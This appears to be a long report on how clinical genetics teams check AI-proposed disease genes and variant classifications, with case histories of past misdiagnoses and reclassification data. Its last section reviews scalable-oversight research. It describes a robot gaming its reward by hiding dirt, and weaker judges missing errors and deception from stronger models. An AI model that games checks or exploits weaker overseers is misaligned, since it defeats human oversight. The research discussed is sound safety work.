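Specialists do not assign points to contradictory evidence, such as a population study that finds the supposedly harmful variants in too many healthy people, or a reanalysis of the original family that suggests a different cause. They weigh it against the supporting evidence and can rate the link "disputed" or "refuted". Genes with either rating are unsuitable for diagnostic testing. Refuting a link is difficult because a small study may have missed a real effect. Curators initially rated the link between *RAD51D* and breast cancer "disputed", but a specialist raised it to "limited", partly because the negative studies were too small to rule the gene out.

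The point system makes it hard to establish a gene's link to disease from one patient. On Broeren and colleagues' panel, a variant that disables the gene earns 1.5 points by default, or 2 if it is de novo. Most other variants earn 0.1, or 0.5 if de novo. Four patients with de novo disabling variants would provide 8 points, enough for a "moderate" classification, while four with de novo missense variants would provide only 2. A high predictor score alone does not raise these figures.

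A patient's result can change as evidence about the gene accumulates. *Paternal De Novo Variant of TAOK1 in a Fetus* describes a fetus with brain abnormalities and a de novo variant in *TAOK1*. In November 2020, the standard catalogue OMIM listed no disease for the gene. The team found a paper on eight patients with de novo variants in the gene, applied ClinGen's rules and rated the gene's link to disease as moderate, which they needed before they could classify the variant as likely pathogenic.

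A gene can also have a well-established link to one disease and none to another. In the Boston study's neuromuscular group, damaging variants in *HSPB8* and *CDK13* did not fully match the genes' best-known disorders. OpenAI suggests that those disorders may be broader than previously recognized, which more cases and laboratory work would have to confirm.

### Finding a second patient

The team usually looks next for an unrelated patient with a damaging variant in the same gene and similar features. Most hospitals will never see one, so they use Matchmaker Exchange, a network that connects databases of unsolved cases around the world. A clinician submits the candidate gene and the patient's features, and the network searches for other teams with the same candidate. If there is a match, the two teams compare their patients in detail.

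How much a match proves depends mainly on how easily it could happen by chance. If the gene has nothing to do with the disease, the expected number of coincidental matches is

N × q × s,

where N is the number of patients in the databases, q is the chance that a patient has a suitable variant in this gene anyway, and s is the share of patients whose features would count as similar.

Suppose the databases hold 50,000 patients and the team is looking for de novo variants that change the protein. At the earlier rate of 1.5 per person across 20,000 genes, q is 0.000075, so about four patients in the databases will have one in this gene by chance. Suppose too that if the gene causes the disease, there is a 60% chance that the databases contain another patient with it. The table compares a common feature with a rare combination. Apart from the mutation rate, the numbers are invented.

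| Shared features | s | Chance of a match if the gene is irrelevant | Chance of a match if it is the cause | A match multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental delay | 30% | 68% | 87% | 1.3 |
| A rare combination | 0.1% | 0.4% | 60% | 160 |

If the gene started with a 1% chance of being the cause, a match on developmental delay would raise that chance to 1.3%, while a match on the rare combination would raise it to 62%.

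These figures assume that the team submitted one gene and decided beforehand what would count as similar. A team that submits ten candidates has about ten times the chance of a coincidental match. After finding a match, clinicians may notice resemblances they would otherwise have ignored, and a language model can easily describe two loosely similar patients as having one syndrome. The two teams can reduce this risk if each writes down its patient's most distinctive features before seeing the other's notes.

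The patients' ancestry also matters for inherited variants. Two apparently unrelated patients may have inherited the same harmless variant from a distant ancestor. Children of related parents often have two identical copies of many rare variants, any of which could be the cause, so Broeren and colleagues' panel gives such cases fewer points. However, it counts every patient in whom the same variant arose de novo, because each mutation occurred independently.

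### Large cohorts and animal models

Researchers can also look for genes with more de novo variants in patients than chance would produce. They estimate each gene's expected number from its mutation rate, then test whether the observed number is higher than expected. Nobody has to judge whether two patients look alike.

A cohort of about 31,000 patients with severe developmental disorders had 19,821 different de novo missense variants, or roughly one per gene. Because researchers test about 20,000 genes, linking one to disease requires a result that would occur by chance less than 2.5 times in a million. This keeps the overall chance of a false discovery below 5%. By the Poisson formula for rare events, a gene expected to have one variant by chance would need nine to meet that threshold. Fewer can be enough with methods that give more weight to damaging variants, but one or two patients rarely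 are.

A 2020 analysis of this cohort linked 28 new genes to developmental disorders, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute. The researchers estimated that about 1,000 more remained undiscovered and that finding them all would take ten times as much data. Large cohorts still produce major discoveries. Genomics England's *National Genomic Research Library data leads to new diagnoses* reports that two groups identified *RNU4-2* in 2024 as one of the most common single-gene causes of neurodevelopmental disorders. Both groups used data from the same library, so their agreement was not fully independent.

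When there are too few patients to establish the link, animal models can provide supporting evidence. Broeren and colleagues' panel gives 2 points by default to a model that reproduces the human syndrome, and up to 4 if the animal carries a human disease variant. A model that reproduces too few of the patients' features gets 1 point. An experiment that only reduces the gene's activity also gets 1 point unless restoring the normal gene corrects the problem, because the method used to reduce it might have harmed the animal.

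### *S1PR1* and vitiligo

The Boston model's suggestion about *S1PR1* is at the start of this process. It concerned one of the centre's oldest cases, which staff had examined several times. The patient had vitiligo (patches of skin without pigment), a heart defect in which the main arteries are switched, and high blood pressure in the lungs.

The model selected a deletion in *S1PR1*, a gene for a cell-surface receptor that helps control the movement of immune cells. The deletion removes 11 amino acids from the receptor. According to the model's explanation, this could change the receptor's shape and signalling in a way that reduces pigment production and helps immune cells stay in the skin. Vitiligo involves an immune attack on pigment cells, so the two effects together could explain the patches.

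In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Catherine Brownstein recalls that her first reaction to the model's proposal of *S1PR1* was "What? No." She decided to pursue the gene after reading the model's sources, which included a paper from about 2000 that recommended seriously considering *S1PR1* as a cause of vitiligo, and several others that filled in the biological pathway. Brownstein says a person searching the literature tends to stop at about the fourth page of results, but the model found the connection on page 30. She then discovered that the scientist who first cloned the gene worked in the next building, and they are now investigating it together.

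Her reaction shows why expert judgement is a poor final test of a newly proposed disease gene. Her initial disbelief was not evidence against *S1PR1*, and her later interest adds little support. The old paper makes the link more plausible, but it is not independent support because the model had already used it.

The link remains unproven, and OpenAI says it needs further experiments. One patient with a small deletion would support a "limited" rating at most, which would leave the variant a VUS. OpenAI's summary also explains only the vitiligo, not the heart defect or the lung problem. Vitiligo affects roughly 1 person in 100, so another patient with vitiligo and an *S1PR1* variant would add little evidence. A patient with all three conditions and a similar variant would be much stronger evidence. Researchers could also put the deletion into pigment cells and immune cells to test the two predicted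 effects separately.

### popEVE's 123 candidate genes

popEVE, a model from Harvard Medical School and the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, proposes new disease genes on a much larger scale. Its developers wanted to find causes in patients whose disease is so rare that no second case may exist.

Most variant effect predictors can rank variants within a gene but are unreliable for comparing different genes. A variant may completely disable a protein that people can live without, such as one of the many smell receptors. Orenbuch, Kollasch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative modeling of the human proteome*, a preprint of the later *Nature Genetics* paper, describe how popEVE addresses this:

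1. Two existing models score each missense variant. EVE compares versions of the same protein across species, and ESM1v is a language model trained on protein sequences.
2. A statistical model learns how these scores relate to whether a variant appears in UK Biobank, a database of about 500,000 British volunteers. If people in the database often carry supposedly damaging variants in a gene, popEVE treats that gene's variants as less severe.
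3. The adjusted scores put variants from all genes on one scale.

The developers applied popEVE to the cohort of 31,000 patients. They set a strict threshold from the distribution of scores, without giving the model data on who was ill, and 1,163 de novo variants passed it, more than 15 times as many as expected by chance. The threshold and a gene-level analysis together identified 442 genes. The preprint's abstract counts 123 of these as new, but the main text also gives counts of 124 and, for genes found with the threshold alone, 119. According to BIST's *AI learns from the tree of life to support rare disease diagnosis* (2025), 104 of the 123 appeared in only one or two patients.

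A 15-fold excess is strong evidence for the list as a whole but weaker evidence for the new genes on it. Chance would produce up to 78 of the 1,163 variants (1,163 / 15). Only a little over a quarter of the genes that can carry such a severe variant had a known link to disease. If the chance variants were spread evenly across those genes, nearly 60 would fall in genes without a known link, where each could look like a discovery. Chance could then account for as many as half of the 119. This is a rough upper estimate, because known disease genes may have more places where a severe variant can occur and some of the variants counted as chance may cause disease.

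As further evidence for the new genes, Orenbuch and colleagues report that about half of the new proteins interact directly with proteins already linked to developmental disorders, and that in 87 of 100 proteins with a suitable known structure, the variant lies close to where the protein binds another molecule. Both findings are encouraging, but popEVE favours parts of proteins that have barely changed during evolution, and these are often binding sites in essential proteins. Comparing the candidates with equally conserved genes would be a fairer test than comparing them with random ones.

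Independent confirmation is more persuasive. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* reports that other laboratories have since confirmed 25 of the genes. Spichak's *AI Models Could Improve Diagnosis and Care for Rare Diseases* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Orenbuch put the number at more than 25 and said the genes had entered a database of known disease genes. These confirmations came after the preprint, so they were real tests of its predictions.

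That leaves just under 100 candidates without reported confirmation. Some of these may be wrong, and others may be correct but not yet found in a second patient, so the confirmed 20% or so is a minimum for the share that is correct rather than an estimate of popEVE's accuracy. The confirmed genes were probably also easier to confirm, because a second study is more likely when a gene has more patients.

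Two figures in the publicity for popEVE are easy to misread. BIST reports that popEVE ranked the causal variant as the most damaging in the child's genome in 98% of solved cases. In the preprint, that figure refers to 513 patients with a de novo variant that popEVE had already scored as severe, so a top ranking was likely. The Broad Institute's article says the analysis led to a diagnosis in about a third of cases, but the preprint presents candidate variants, not confirmed diagnoses. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A research team with Spanish participation creates an AI model* (2025), Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist who was not involved, said that other groups still had to confirm popEVE's reliability on new cases.

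popEVE also covers only changes to proteins. It could not have found *RNU4-2*, which makes an RNA molecule that never becomes a protein.

### Genes that specialists tested for years

Human experts have also accepted plausible genes too readily. Brugada syndrome is an inherited heart rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. Variants that disable *SCN5A*, a gene for a sodium channel in heart cells, explain only about a fifth of cases. Researchers looked for the remaining causes in genes for other channels and the proteins that work with them. They found rare variants in these genes in patients, and laboratories around the world added the genes to their tests, as *Brugada Syndrome* recounts.

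Larger datasets then undermined most of these links. The supposedly harmful variants were too common in the general population to cause a rare dominant disease. When researchers compared patients with healthy people, only *SCN5A* had a significant excess of rare variants. In *Reappraisal of Reported Genes for Sudden Arrhythmic Death* (2018), Hosseini, Kim and colleagues applied ClinGen's framework to 21 reported genes. The specialists rated only *SCN5A* as definitive and the other 20 as disputed.

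Adler, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *An International, Multicentered, Evidence-Based Reappraisal of Genes*, did the same for long QT syndrome, in which the heart takes too long to reset between beats. *Role of Pharmacogenetics in Adverse Drug Reactions* breaks down the ratings of the 17 reported genes:

- Three were definitive for the typical disease.
- Four had strong or definitive evidence for unusual forms.
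- One had moderate evidence.
- Nine had only limited or disputed evidence.

Teams lose few diagnoses by excluding genes with weak evidence of a link to disease. Testing now finds a variant in about 75% of patients with long QT syndrome, and 90% of those findings are in genes with definitive evidence, according to *Genetics of Sudden Cardiac Death*.

Researchers who examine enough plausible genes will find rare variants in some patients by chance. The specialists understandably mistook such variants for confirmation, because a heart-channel gene is a sensible place to look for the cause of a rhythm disorder. The case for *S1PR1* currently also rests on a plausible mechanism and a rare variant in one patient. A more detailed mechanism would not fix this, because the Brugada genes had good mechanisms too.

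An AI can also repeat these old mistakes. The papers that proposed the disputed genes are still in the literature, and Wright, Thaxton and colleagues (2024) note in *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms* that the claims in such papers tend to favour novelty. A language model could therefore cite a genuine, relevant paper for a link that specialists have since rejected. Before reading the AI's argument, a reviewer can look up the gene in the Gene Curation Coalition's public database, which collects ratings from ClinGen and other groups. DiStefano and colleagues found that pairs of sources in the database conflicted on 5% to 13% of the links they compared, so the reviewer should also check the date and evidence behind a rating.

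## Confirmed diagnoses that turned out to be wrong

Laboratories have reported harmless variants in well-established disease genes as the cause of a patient's illness, and some of these errors went unnoticed for years. The best-documented cases predate today's AI systems, but they arose from misleading reference databases, published papers and family histories, and reviewers now use the same kinds of evidence to check an AI's proposal.

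### Heart variants that were common in Black Americans

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about 1 person in 500 and sometimes kills young athletes. If a laboratory finds the causal variant in a patient, it can test relatives to see who else is at risk. In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016) identified five variants that researchers had blamed for the disease but that were too common in the general population to cause it. They then searched the records of a leading Boston laboratory for patients who had received reports about these variants.

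Between 2005 and 2007, the laboratory told seven patients, aged 15 to 75, that a harmless variant they carried was pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. Three patients had the variant P82S in the gene *TNNI3*, and the other four had G278E in *MYBPC3*. Five patients were of African ancestry, and the laboratory had no record of ancestry for the other two.

Both variants had passed a comparison with healthy people. The researchers who first linked P82S to the disease had 85 healthy controls, and those who linked G278E to it had 100. Neither team explicitly included people of African ancestry among its controls, and neither tested what the variant does to the protein. But one of the G278E researchers later told Manrai and colleagues that some of the patients in that study had African ancestry. A harmless variant could therefore appear in the patients but not the controls only because the two groups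 had different ancestries.

The probability that a control group of n people contains at least one copy of a variant is

1 − (1 − q)^(2n),

where q is the variant's share of all copies of the gene. For G278E, q is 1.57% in Black Americans and 0.0122% in white Americans. A group of 100 white controls would reveal the variant about 2% of the time, and a group of 100 Black controls about 96% of the time. In Manrai and colleagues' simulations, a group of 200 controls had a 50% chance of revealing it if only 20 of them were Black.

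Public sequence data from 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans eventually revealed the error. About 3% of Black Americans carry G278E, but only 0.2% of people have the disease. Even if every Black patient with the disease carried the variant, no more than about 6% of carriers would have it. The laboratory reclassified both variants as benign. The 2016 edition of the Human Gene Mutation Database, an expert-curated catalogue, still listed four of the five common variants as disease-causing.

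Most of the patients did have the disease, so the main danger was to their relatives. A relative who carried the variant might face years of heart scans and advice to give up sport. Worse, a relative without it might hear that they needed no further checks. If the patient's disease is dominant and its true cause is unknown, each of the patient's children still has up to a one in two chance of having inherited it. The laboratory's records did not show whether anyone had contacted the families after the reclassification.

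### A family treated for the wrong disease

The long QT case began when a 13-year-old boy died suddenly. Doctors tested his living brother instead of him, which *Genotyping "Surrogates" Misdiagnoses Deadly Heart Condition* (Grens) calls surrogate testing. The brother had a rare variant, V133I, in *KCNQ1*. *KCNQ1* is an established long QT gene, unlike the nine for which Adler and colleagues found only limited or disputed evidence. The testing company's database listed the variant as the cause of a serious disorder, according to *Genetic testing fumbles, revealing 'dark side' of precision medicine* (Begley, 2016).

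Surgeons implanted a defibrillator in the brother as a precaution. Doctors then tested the father's side of the family and diagnosed long QT syndrome in more than 20 relatives, according to Mayo Clinic's *Sudden cardiac death of teen reminds physicians of promises, challenges*.

Some of the family went to Mayo Clinic for a second opinion. Michael Ackerman, a cardiologist there, soon doubted the diagnosis because none of the relatives he saw had symptoms, and their heart tracings were normal at rest and on a treadmill. His team then tested the dead boy's own DNA and found that he did not carry V133I. In laboratory cells, channels with the variant worked normally. Exome sequencing of the boy and his parents revealed that he had died of a different disease, which no relative had inherited. It was caused by a de novo variant in *DES*, a gene for a structural protein in heart muscle.

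By then the brother's defibrillator had given him two inappropriate shocks.

The original doctors had treated the variant as the cause of a death without establishing that the person who died carried it. They also had evidence against it in the living relatives. Incomplete penetrance can easily explain one healthy carrier, but it is a poor explanation for a whole family that looks well. If, for example, half the people with a harmful variant show signs on a heart tracing, the chance that ten carriers would all have normal tracings is about 1 in 1,000.

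Ackerman says that Mayo Clinic reversed the diagnosis for 40% of the patients who came there diagnosed with long QT syndrome. People who seek a second opinion are more likely to have a doubtful diagnosis, so the rate among all patients with the diagnosis is probably lower. *Long QT molecular autopsy in sudden unexplained death in the young*, an audit from New Zealand, avoids that problem. It covers 128 people who died suddenly between 2006 and 2013 and whose DNA was tested for long QT variants. Testing found a likely pathogenic variant in 27 people, but later research and examinations of their families supported the variant in only 13 of them.

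A genetic result can also lead doctors to replace a sound clinical diagnosis. Norton Healthcare's *Genetic testing reveals new diagnosis for patient* describes a woman whose symptoms fitted CPVT, a heart rhythm disorder that exercise or stress can trigger. In 2002, a research laboratory found a rare variant in *KCNE1*, and her doctors changed the diagnosis to a form of long QT syndrome. Later genetic testing led them to revise it again.

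### A harmful variant reported as uncertain

Reviewers can also fail to recognise a true cause. The best-known example led to the lawsuit *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics*. Most of the facts are in the ruling that decided it, *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2020), from the US District Court for the District of South Carolina.

A boy in South Carolina began having seizures in December 2005, when he was four months old. His neurologist twice noted that he probably had Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy usually caused by a fault in *SCN1A*, a gene for a sodium channel in the brain. Doctors are supposed to avoid sodium-channel blockers in children with Dravet syndrome, but the neurologist prescribed one, carbamazepine, in December 2006 because other drugs had failed and the diagnosis was uncertain. A geneticist in Atlanta ordered an *SCN1A* test but made a preliminary diagnosis of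 mitochondrial disease before the result arrived.

On 30 June 2007, Athena Diagnostics, which Quest now owns, reported that a boy had a variant of unknown significance, Y413N. It faxed and mailed the report to his geneticist, who later could not remember reading it. His neurologist testified that he never saw the report, and he continued to increase the boy's dose of carbamazepine. The boy died in January 2008 after a seizure. His mother, Amy Williams, learned of the result in 2014, when she sought genetic advice before considering another pregnancy. By then Athena had reclassified the variant as pathogenic, and it issued a revised report in January 2015.

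The two sides disagreed about whether the first classification was wrong. Papers from 2006 and 2007 had already linked Y413N to Dravet syndrome, and three Athena employees had co-written the later one. But only one earlier patient was known to have the variant. The variant appeared to be de novo in that child, but nobody had confirmed that the man tested was the biological father. Nancy Spinner, a laboratory director who testified for Athena, thought "uncertain" was the correct classification on that evidence.

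Robert Cook-Deegan, an expert for the family, called the classification an administrative failure to update a database. Athena changed the variant to "disease-associated" on its internal list in April 2009, citing the 2007 paper and some unpublished data. According to Cook-Deegan, Athena had both before it tested the boy. An Athena scientist had testified that the change depended on a 2010 paper that confirmed paternity, which is hard to reconcile with the 2009 date. Even so, the change doesn't prove that the 2007 classification was careless. Competent laboratories often read the same evidence differently, and most specialists who have commented on the case think the original classification was appropriate, according to The DNA Exchange's *What A Mess* (2020).

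Williams sued in February 2016. The companies argued that hers were medical malpractice claims, which state law bars after six years. In June 2018, the South Carolina Supreme Court ruled, with one justice dissenting, that a genetic laboratory counts as a health care provider when it tests for an existing disease at a doctor's request. The federal judge still allowed the case to continue so the parties could investigate whether the alleged mistake was administrative and therefore not subject to the six-year malpractice limit.

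On 4 November 2020, she ruled for the companies without a trial. She found no evidence that the neurologist had received the report, so Williams could not show that its wording had affected the treatment. She also concluded that no reasonable jury could find that the classification was wrong or that any error was merely administrative. The DNA Exchange reports that Williams also faced about $140,000 in court sanctions over deleted or withheld documents. The companies' lawyers offered to drop these costs if Williams stopped discussing the case in public, but she refused.

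The ruling leaves open whether carbamazepine caused the death. A paediatric neurologist testified for the family that the boy would probably not have had the fatal seizure without it. The neurologist who prescribed the drug had suspected the right disease from the symptoms alone, months before the laboratory received the sample. He never saw the laboratory's report, so it could not have changed his prescription, though a firmer classification might have prompted someone to phone him.

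### How often classifications change

The largest studies come from commercial laboratories. CancerNetwork's *Why Cancer Gene Variants Are Frequently Reclassified* and ADLM's *The Case for Reanalyzing Variant Calls* describe the same 1.45 million people, whom one company tested between 2006 and 2018. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* covers 5.5 million patients and 2.6 million variants from 2016 to 2025. Sherloc is one laboratory's points-based system for classifying variants. The study counts reversals, in which a variant called harmful turned out to be harmless or the other way round.

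| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CancerNetwork | Pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants that later changed class | 0.7% |
| CancerNetwork | Benign or likely benign variants that later changed class | 0.2% |
| ADLM | Uncertain results that later changed class | nearly 25% |
| *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* | Reversals, earliest version (13 of 2,909) | 0.45% |
| *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* | Reversals, latest version (7 of 61,587) | 0.011% |

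The 25% is a share of the results on patients' reports, so a variant that many patients share is counted many times. Across all classes, only 6% of the distinct variants in that cohort were reclassified.

Most variants of uncertain significance (VUS) that change class turn out to be harmless. In cardiology tests at Ambry Genetics, 1,330 of 1,406 reclassified VUS (95%) moved to the benign side and 76 (5%) to the pathogenic side. One project to downgrade variants in the gene *TTN* accounts for 238 of the changes, but without it the benign share would still be about 93%. In a larger series of hereditary cancer tests, about 20% of all reclassifications were upgrades to pathogenic or likely pathogenic, according to *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* (2025).

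These rates count only the errors that laboratories discover. The label "likely pathogenic" allows for about 10% of such variants to be harmless. In ClinVar, laboratories had downgraded only 171 of 36,808 recent likely pathogenic classifications (0.5%) by mid-2019, and had upgraded 625 to pathogenic. The downgrade rate alone can't show whether laboratories are far more accurate than the label requires or most of their mistakes are still undiscovered. The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification* describes an accuracy study of more than two million variants that also relied on how classifications changed over time, a method that can't distinguish a correct classification from a wrong one that nobody has revisited.

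The fortyfold fall in Sherloc's reversal rate has a similar weakness. Variants classified with the earliest version had up to nine years to be reversed, while those classified with the latest version had much less time, so part of the fall would have happened even if accuracy had stayed the same. The study better supports Sherloc's point scores, which strongly predicted whether upgrades or downgrades were more common (r² = 0.95).

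Rates for individual diseases can also differ greatly from the average. *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* reports that in one study of arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy, another inherited heart disease, 10% of patients lost their diagnosis after a laboratory downgraded their variant.

A variant can change class even when nobody has learned anything new about it. *Reassessment of variants of uncertain significance in tumor suppressor genes* applied ClinGen's newer rules for family and phenotype evidence to 101 VUS, and 31 became likely pathogenic. In the Sherloc study, criteria the laboratory had since added contributed to the change for 73% of the 3,834 early VUS that later changed class.

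Some of those criteria use AI. When the Sherloc researchers removed the AI-related criteria from 615,341 recent classifications, 21% changed. A team that sends an AI's proposal to this laboratory may therefore get back a classification that also depends on AI, and a later recheck with the same criteria could repeat any mistake in it.

### Who tells the patient

A reclassification helps a patient only if the laboratory re-examines the variant and issues a new report, the report reaches the patient's doctor, and the doctor can still contact the patient. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time (an invented figure), only about 41% of patients would hear about the change.

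Figures on how often families learn of a changed result are hard to find. Manrai and colleagues had access to the laboratory's own records and still could not tell whether the affected families had been told. The published surveys are mostly about who should act. *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* cites one in which 59% of clinicians thought laboratories should start the process, but only 39% of laboratory directors agreed. No law explicitly requires routine reinterpretation, and professional bodies differ in their guidance. The European Society of Human Genetics expects laboratories to contact the clinician after reclassifying a variant, but does not require them to look for changes.

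American rules require a laboratory to notify the doctor promptly when it finds an error in a report. In the *SCN1A* case, Spinner argued that this duty did not apply, because a classification that was reasonable in 2007 did not become an error when new evidence arrived. She also said laboratories commonly issue revised reports only on request. By her reasoning, Athena had no obligation to tell anyone in 2009 that it now considered the boy's variant pathogenic. Marchant, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *From Genetics to Genomics*, found no clear standard for when a laboratory or clinician must re-examine an old result, or for who should pay.

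Many variant reclassifications make no difference to treatment. In one study of patients tested for inherited cancer risk, about 7% had a variant that was later reclassified, and about 12% of those reclassifications could have significantly altered the patient's care. That is fewer than 1 patient in 100, which helps explain why laboratories are reluctant to recontact everyone, but it would still be thousands of people in a cohort of a million.

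### Withdrawn diagnoses that began with an AI

There seems to be no well-known published case in which an AI proposed a genetic diagnosis, a team confirmed it and reported it to the family, and the diagnosis was later withdrawn. Teams have rejected many AI proposals during review, but those never became diagnoses.

This is weak evidence that AI-proposed diagnoses are reliable, partly because few of them have detailed published follow-up so far. The Boston study produced 18 diagnoses. Even if someone had rechecked all 18 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 15% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

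The Boston team's diagnoses are also recent, dating from 2025, whereas the cardiomyopathy errors came to light years after the reports. Finding those errors required sequence data from thousands of people, and the long QT error was found because a family sought a second opinion. Many rare variants may never be seen in a second family.

If a laboratory did withdraw such a diagnosis, outsiders might not learn that an AI had been involved. The laboratory has to give the variant's new class in its amended report, but it doesn't have to say what first drew attention to the gene. Hospitals could make these failures visible by recording whether an AI or a person proposed each diagnosis and following both groups for the same number of years.

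### What caused the failures

**Shared bias in reference data** caused the cardiomyopathy errors. A second reader would not have helped much, because any reviewer or AI relying on the same control groups would have made the same mistake. Reference data for people of African ancestry has improved greatly since then, but the problem persists elsewhere. *Geographical and Ethnic Heterogeneity in Genetic Dilated Cardiomyopathies* notes that knowledge of the genetics of dilated cardiomyopathy still comes mainly from people of European ancestry.

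When an AI describes a variant as absent from a database, the reviewer should ask how many people of the patient's ancestry the database contains. If a variant is absent from n people, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/(2n). One reference group that Manrai and colleagues examined had only 66 people of Mexican ancestry. A variant absent from that group could still have a frequency of 2.3%, which is far too high for a variant that causes a severe dominant disease.

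**Evidence counted twice** is harder to see in the records, but the long QT family shows how it can happen. Doctors diagnosed the relatives only because they carried V133I, so anyone who then compared the diagnoses with the test results would have found that the variant matched the disease perfectly in more than 20 people. Databases can create the same kind of circular evidence when an entry and the paper behind it look like two sources. Athena's scientists correctly avoided double counting when they treated two papers about one *SCN1A* patient as a single observation, but this was part of the reason they left a harmful variant in the uncertain class.

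The errors in the long QT and *SCN1A* cases happened partly because doctors **neglected the phenotype**. The long QT relatives had normal hearts, which should have counted against the variant. The boy with seizures had symptoms typical of Dravet syndrome, which should have led his doctors to follow up the *SCN1A* result and question the mitochondrial diagnosis. In both families, the clinical evidence was available before the genetic result and was inexpensive, since a heart tracing costs far less than a defibrillator.

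Errors lasted because no one rechecked the diagnoses later. Athena changed its internal classification of Y413N in 2009 but did not revise the boy's report for more than five years. AI could make rechecking much cheaper, but hospitals mostly use it to reanalyse unsolved cases. Patients with a wrong diagnosis are counted as solved, so they are the least likely to be rechecked even though they need it most. A hospital could also run the model on a random sample of its solved cases and reopen those where its diagnosis differs from the recorded one, as the Boston team did on a small scale during its trial runs.

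## What carries over to supervising AI in other fields

AI researchers study a general form of these clinical teams' problem, called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Most experiments use exam questions, code, puzzles or games. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. Clinical genetics teams already check AI answers about real patients, so their experience is useful evidence about which kinds of check work.

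### Where the idea came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated oversight as a limited resource, using the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot would learn from a user who spent hours inspecting each result, but nobody has the time, so developers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then score well by hiding the mess under a rug.

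*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks into three levels. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks themselves. At the second level, they cannot do the task but can recognise a good result, as with a robot's backflip. At the hardest level, they cannot reliably judge an answer even when it comes with an explanation, because the flaw may be too subtle. The paper compares the first two levels to P and NP, computer scientists' terms for problems whose answers are easy to compute and easy to check, respectively. For the hardest level, it proposes that two AIs argue in front of a human judge, on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) suggests splitting a hard question into easier ones and combining the answers.

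Bowman and colleagues wanted to test such methods before AI surpassed the best experts. In their design, called sandwiching, the model is better at a task than ordinary participants but worse than specialists. The participants supervise the model without expert help, and the specialists then grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. In a small trial with exam questions and long stories, participants who could question an unreliable chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

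A team reanalysing unsolved cases has no specialist who can grade its final answers. Testing on solved cases partly makes up for this, although the Boston trial runs showed that the recorded diagnoses can also be wrong.

### When a weaker judge can check a stronger model

More recent experiments often use AI models as the judges. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. The checkers were less likely to recognise a correct answer when the problem was hard, and they missed more errors when a stronger model had made them. Both effects are a problem for a team that asks a strong model about its hardest cases. The models are old and weak by current standards, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

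*FormalJudge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for deception. Across pairings of judges and agents of four sizes, the judges' accuracy fell as the agents became more capable, and a method that relied on formal checks outperformed the judges by a growing margin. Many genetic tests should have the same advantage, because a relative's blood sample gives the same result however persuasive the AI is.

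A geneticist who reads one AI's argument for one gene is in what researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than when two models argued for opposing answers. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This is less of a danger in genetics because the reviewer can open the patient's data and the cited papers.

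Adding a critic sometimes helps a weaker judge reject wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings, the critic cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no significant difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

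A genetics team could try this with little effort by having a second model argue against the proposed gene. The team should first test this critic on solved cases, because a critic no better than the reviewers would mostly give them more to read. The choice of critic also matters. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model of the same size from a different family was as good a checker as a much stronger one. On open-ended factual questions, which are closer to naming a gene, a stronger checker did help.

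### Is checking easier than finding?

The case for optimism about scalable oversight is that checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example, since anyone can check a completed grid. It also gives diets as a counterexample, since anyone can invent one in a minute but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

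Some AI proposals in genetics are easy to check and others are hard. Checking is easy when the answer is specific, a test for it exists, the test does not depend on the AI, and a wrong answer would fail the test. The table shows how far each condition holds for different proposals.

| Proposal | Specific? | Test exists? | Independent of the AI? | Wrong answer fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large deletion that the AI inferred from poor readings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there is no deletion |
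| A rare variant in a dominant disease gene, parents untested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, if all carriers fall ill |
| A known pathogenic variant | Yes | Yes, for its presence | Partly, because the AI may have used the same database | Often not, if the variant is real but irrelevant |
| An uncertain variant, family data already in the file | Yes | Sometimes | Only if the evidence is new | Sometimes |
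| A gene with no known link to disease | Yes | Only through new research | Mostly | Eventually, perhaps after years |
| "No genetic cause found" | No | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

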